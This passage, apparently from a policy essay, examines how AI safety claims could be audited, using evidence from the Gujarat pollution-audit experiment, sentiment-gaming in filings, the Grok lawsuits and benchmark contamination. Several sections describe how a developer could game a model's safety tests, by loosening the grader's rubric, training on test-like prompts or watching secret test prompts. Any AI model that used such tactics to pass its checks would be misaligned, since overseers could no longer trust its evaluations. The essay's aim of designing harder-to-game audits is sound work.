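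So far this is what a regulator would hope for, but the companies also adjusted their tone. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and it became a leading source for software that scores the sentiment of filings. Companies with many software readers then used fewer of the listed words. They did not cut back on the negative words in an older Harvard list, which investors and researchers had long used to judge how filings sounded to human readers. If those companies had simply had better news to report, they should have used fewer words from both lists.

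The companies may also have changed how they spoke. In 43,462 recordings of conference calls, managers who expected more of their audience to be software sounded more positive and, to a lesser degree, more excited. The change after 2011 is good evidence that companies write for the scoring rule once they know it, although bulk downloads are only a rough measure of who reads a filing. These findings don't show that investors were misled.

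M's equivalent of the word list is `upper_bound_95`, which the library's software compares with 0.01. The developer could lower it by making M safer, or by revising the grader's rubric until borderline answers count as acceptable. Buyers could make gaming harder by keeping some of their rules private and having people read a sample of records in full. Reading takes staff time, and private rules are unfair to developers who would have met them had they known about them. A public library may not be allowed to use private rules.

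### When the developer pays the auditor

An outside auditor could catch much of this, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effects of that arrangement comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The system was strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

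The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

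Under the existing system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low one. The reported market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

False passes fell by 80% under the new system. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors joining. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement.

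Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though they have other evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year helped. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. AI is a harder case in one respect, because two competent graders may disagree about whether an answer counts as prohibited help, whereas two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings.

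Credit ratings show a similar pattern, though the evidence isn't experimental. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Automation can make unfounded audits easier to produce. Delve, a start-up that sells AI-powered compliance certification, faces such an accusation over SOC 2 reports, which describe a company's security controls. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that an anonymous group of former customers examined 494 of them and alleges that 493 were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors, and that drafts contained conclusions written in advance. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates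 could explain a lot of shared wording, and the figure of 493 comes from the accusers, so the case is a reason for caution, but fraud has not been proven.

A registry could compare the text of each new audit report with earlier reports and flag near-copies. Honest auditors use templates too, so someone would have to read the flagged reports. A better check is to ask for the raw test answers, which should differ between products even if the report's wording doesn't.

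Who pays the assessor will matter more as the market grows. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, has launched a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks. If clients choose and pay their own assessors under such a scheme, buyers would have good reason to ask whether anyone repeats a sample of the tests.

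### Does legal risk reward vagueness?

Recent cases only partly support the worry that liability for false statements rewards vague claims. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, explains that the states treat published safety statements as misrepresentations. They allege that the companies told consumers their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualized images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. The companies can contest the allegations, and a spokesperson said the company acts against the accounts of users who try to defeat the safeguards.

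In its complaint, Oregon cites a model card that describes Grok 4's safeguards. The state also alleges that a very precise statement was misleading. Elon Musk had posted that he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors produced by Grok. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing numbers is legally risky.

But the complaint also relies on vague statements, such as "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and a reference to "measures to limit undesirable training data and outputs". Vagueness may make a case harder to prove, but it doesn't prevent one. Silence doesn't either, since both states allege that the companies failed to disclose known problems. Oregon also challenges some of the design choices themselves.

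The US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI points the same way. CBS News reports that the agency is looking into possible consumer protection violations and has asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators who can demand internal documents don't need a precise public claim, since they can compare even a general assurance with what the company knew. Until the investigation produces a finding, however, it can't show whether precise or vague statements fare worse.

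Access to documents creates a different problem, because a log of 19 failed runs could become evidence that the developer knew about a danger. Some developers would respond by fixing the danger, and others by not running the test. Their choice may depend partly on the size of the penalties. Robinson gives maximums of $25,000 per willful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, but the total could be trivial or enormous depending on how a court counts violations.

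Legal risk can also discourage gaming. In a later abstract, Cao reports that companies adjusted their tone to suit software more when they faced less risk of litigation. Removing liability for claim records would therefore be a mistake, and any safe harbour (a rule that protects a company from penalties if it meets set conditions) should be narrow.

For M, the safe harbour might require the developer to have registered the claim before the test, disclosed every attempt, given outsiders access to check the falsifier, and corrected the record within days of learning it was wrong. It would not protect knowingly false claims. Since the penalties in both states' suits depend on willfulness, a developer that met these conditions would probably already have a good defence, and the safe harbour would mainly make the outcome predictable.

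If the safe harbour protects developers from lawsuits as well as regulators' fines, people harmed by a claim that was wrong but honest bear the loss. Developers might also register dozens of trivial claims to gain immunity. Limiting the protection to a regulator's list of required claims would remove most of the incentive to do this. Requiring those claims would also stop developers from staying silent because it is safer, which a safe harbour alone would not do.

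### Hidden tests and random reruns

If M's developer has the prompts in R-suite 4, it can train M to refuse those prompts without making it any safer on others. To measure the benefit of training on data from the same source as a test, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. The result matters for M because it shows that familiarity with the kind of question can double a score on a fixed test.

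An outside body could keep its own class-R requests secret and use them for the official test. But if it sent them through M's ordinary online service, the developer could see them. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models receive every prompt Arena sends them. The outside body would have to retire each request after one use or run M on hardware the developer can't monitor. Constantly writing new requests is expensive and makes results harder to compare from year to year. Secret requests are also harder to challenge, so a badly written one could cause a good model to fail without anyone finding out why.

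Random reruns are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced visits. Suppose an outside body retests 20% of registered claims with 2,000 fresh requests each. A model with a true rate of 1.5% that passed the small test by luck would almost certainly fail the retest, but its developer would still have an 80% chance of avoiding one. If the only consequence of failing were losing the approval, a developer who gambled on an undeserved pass would lose little more than the cost of testing.

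A penalty changes that, but it should apply only when a rerun triggers M's falsifier of 30 prohibited answers, since honest developers can miss the gate by chance. A model with a rate of 1.5% would trigger the falsifier about half the time. Its developer would then have roughly a 10% chance of paying the penalty and an 80% chance of keeping the approval. The gamble would stop being worthwhile once the penalty was about eight times the value of the approval.

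That is a large penalty for a product with millions of users, so it may be easier to rerun tests more often. Retesting every claim about the most widely used models would require 2,000 graded answers per claim, a small expense compared with developing the models. Occasional reruns would be enough for developers that file many records. If each claim had a 20% chance of being rerun, a developer with ten unfounded claims would avoid every rerun only 11% of the time.
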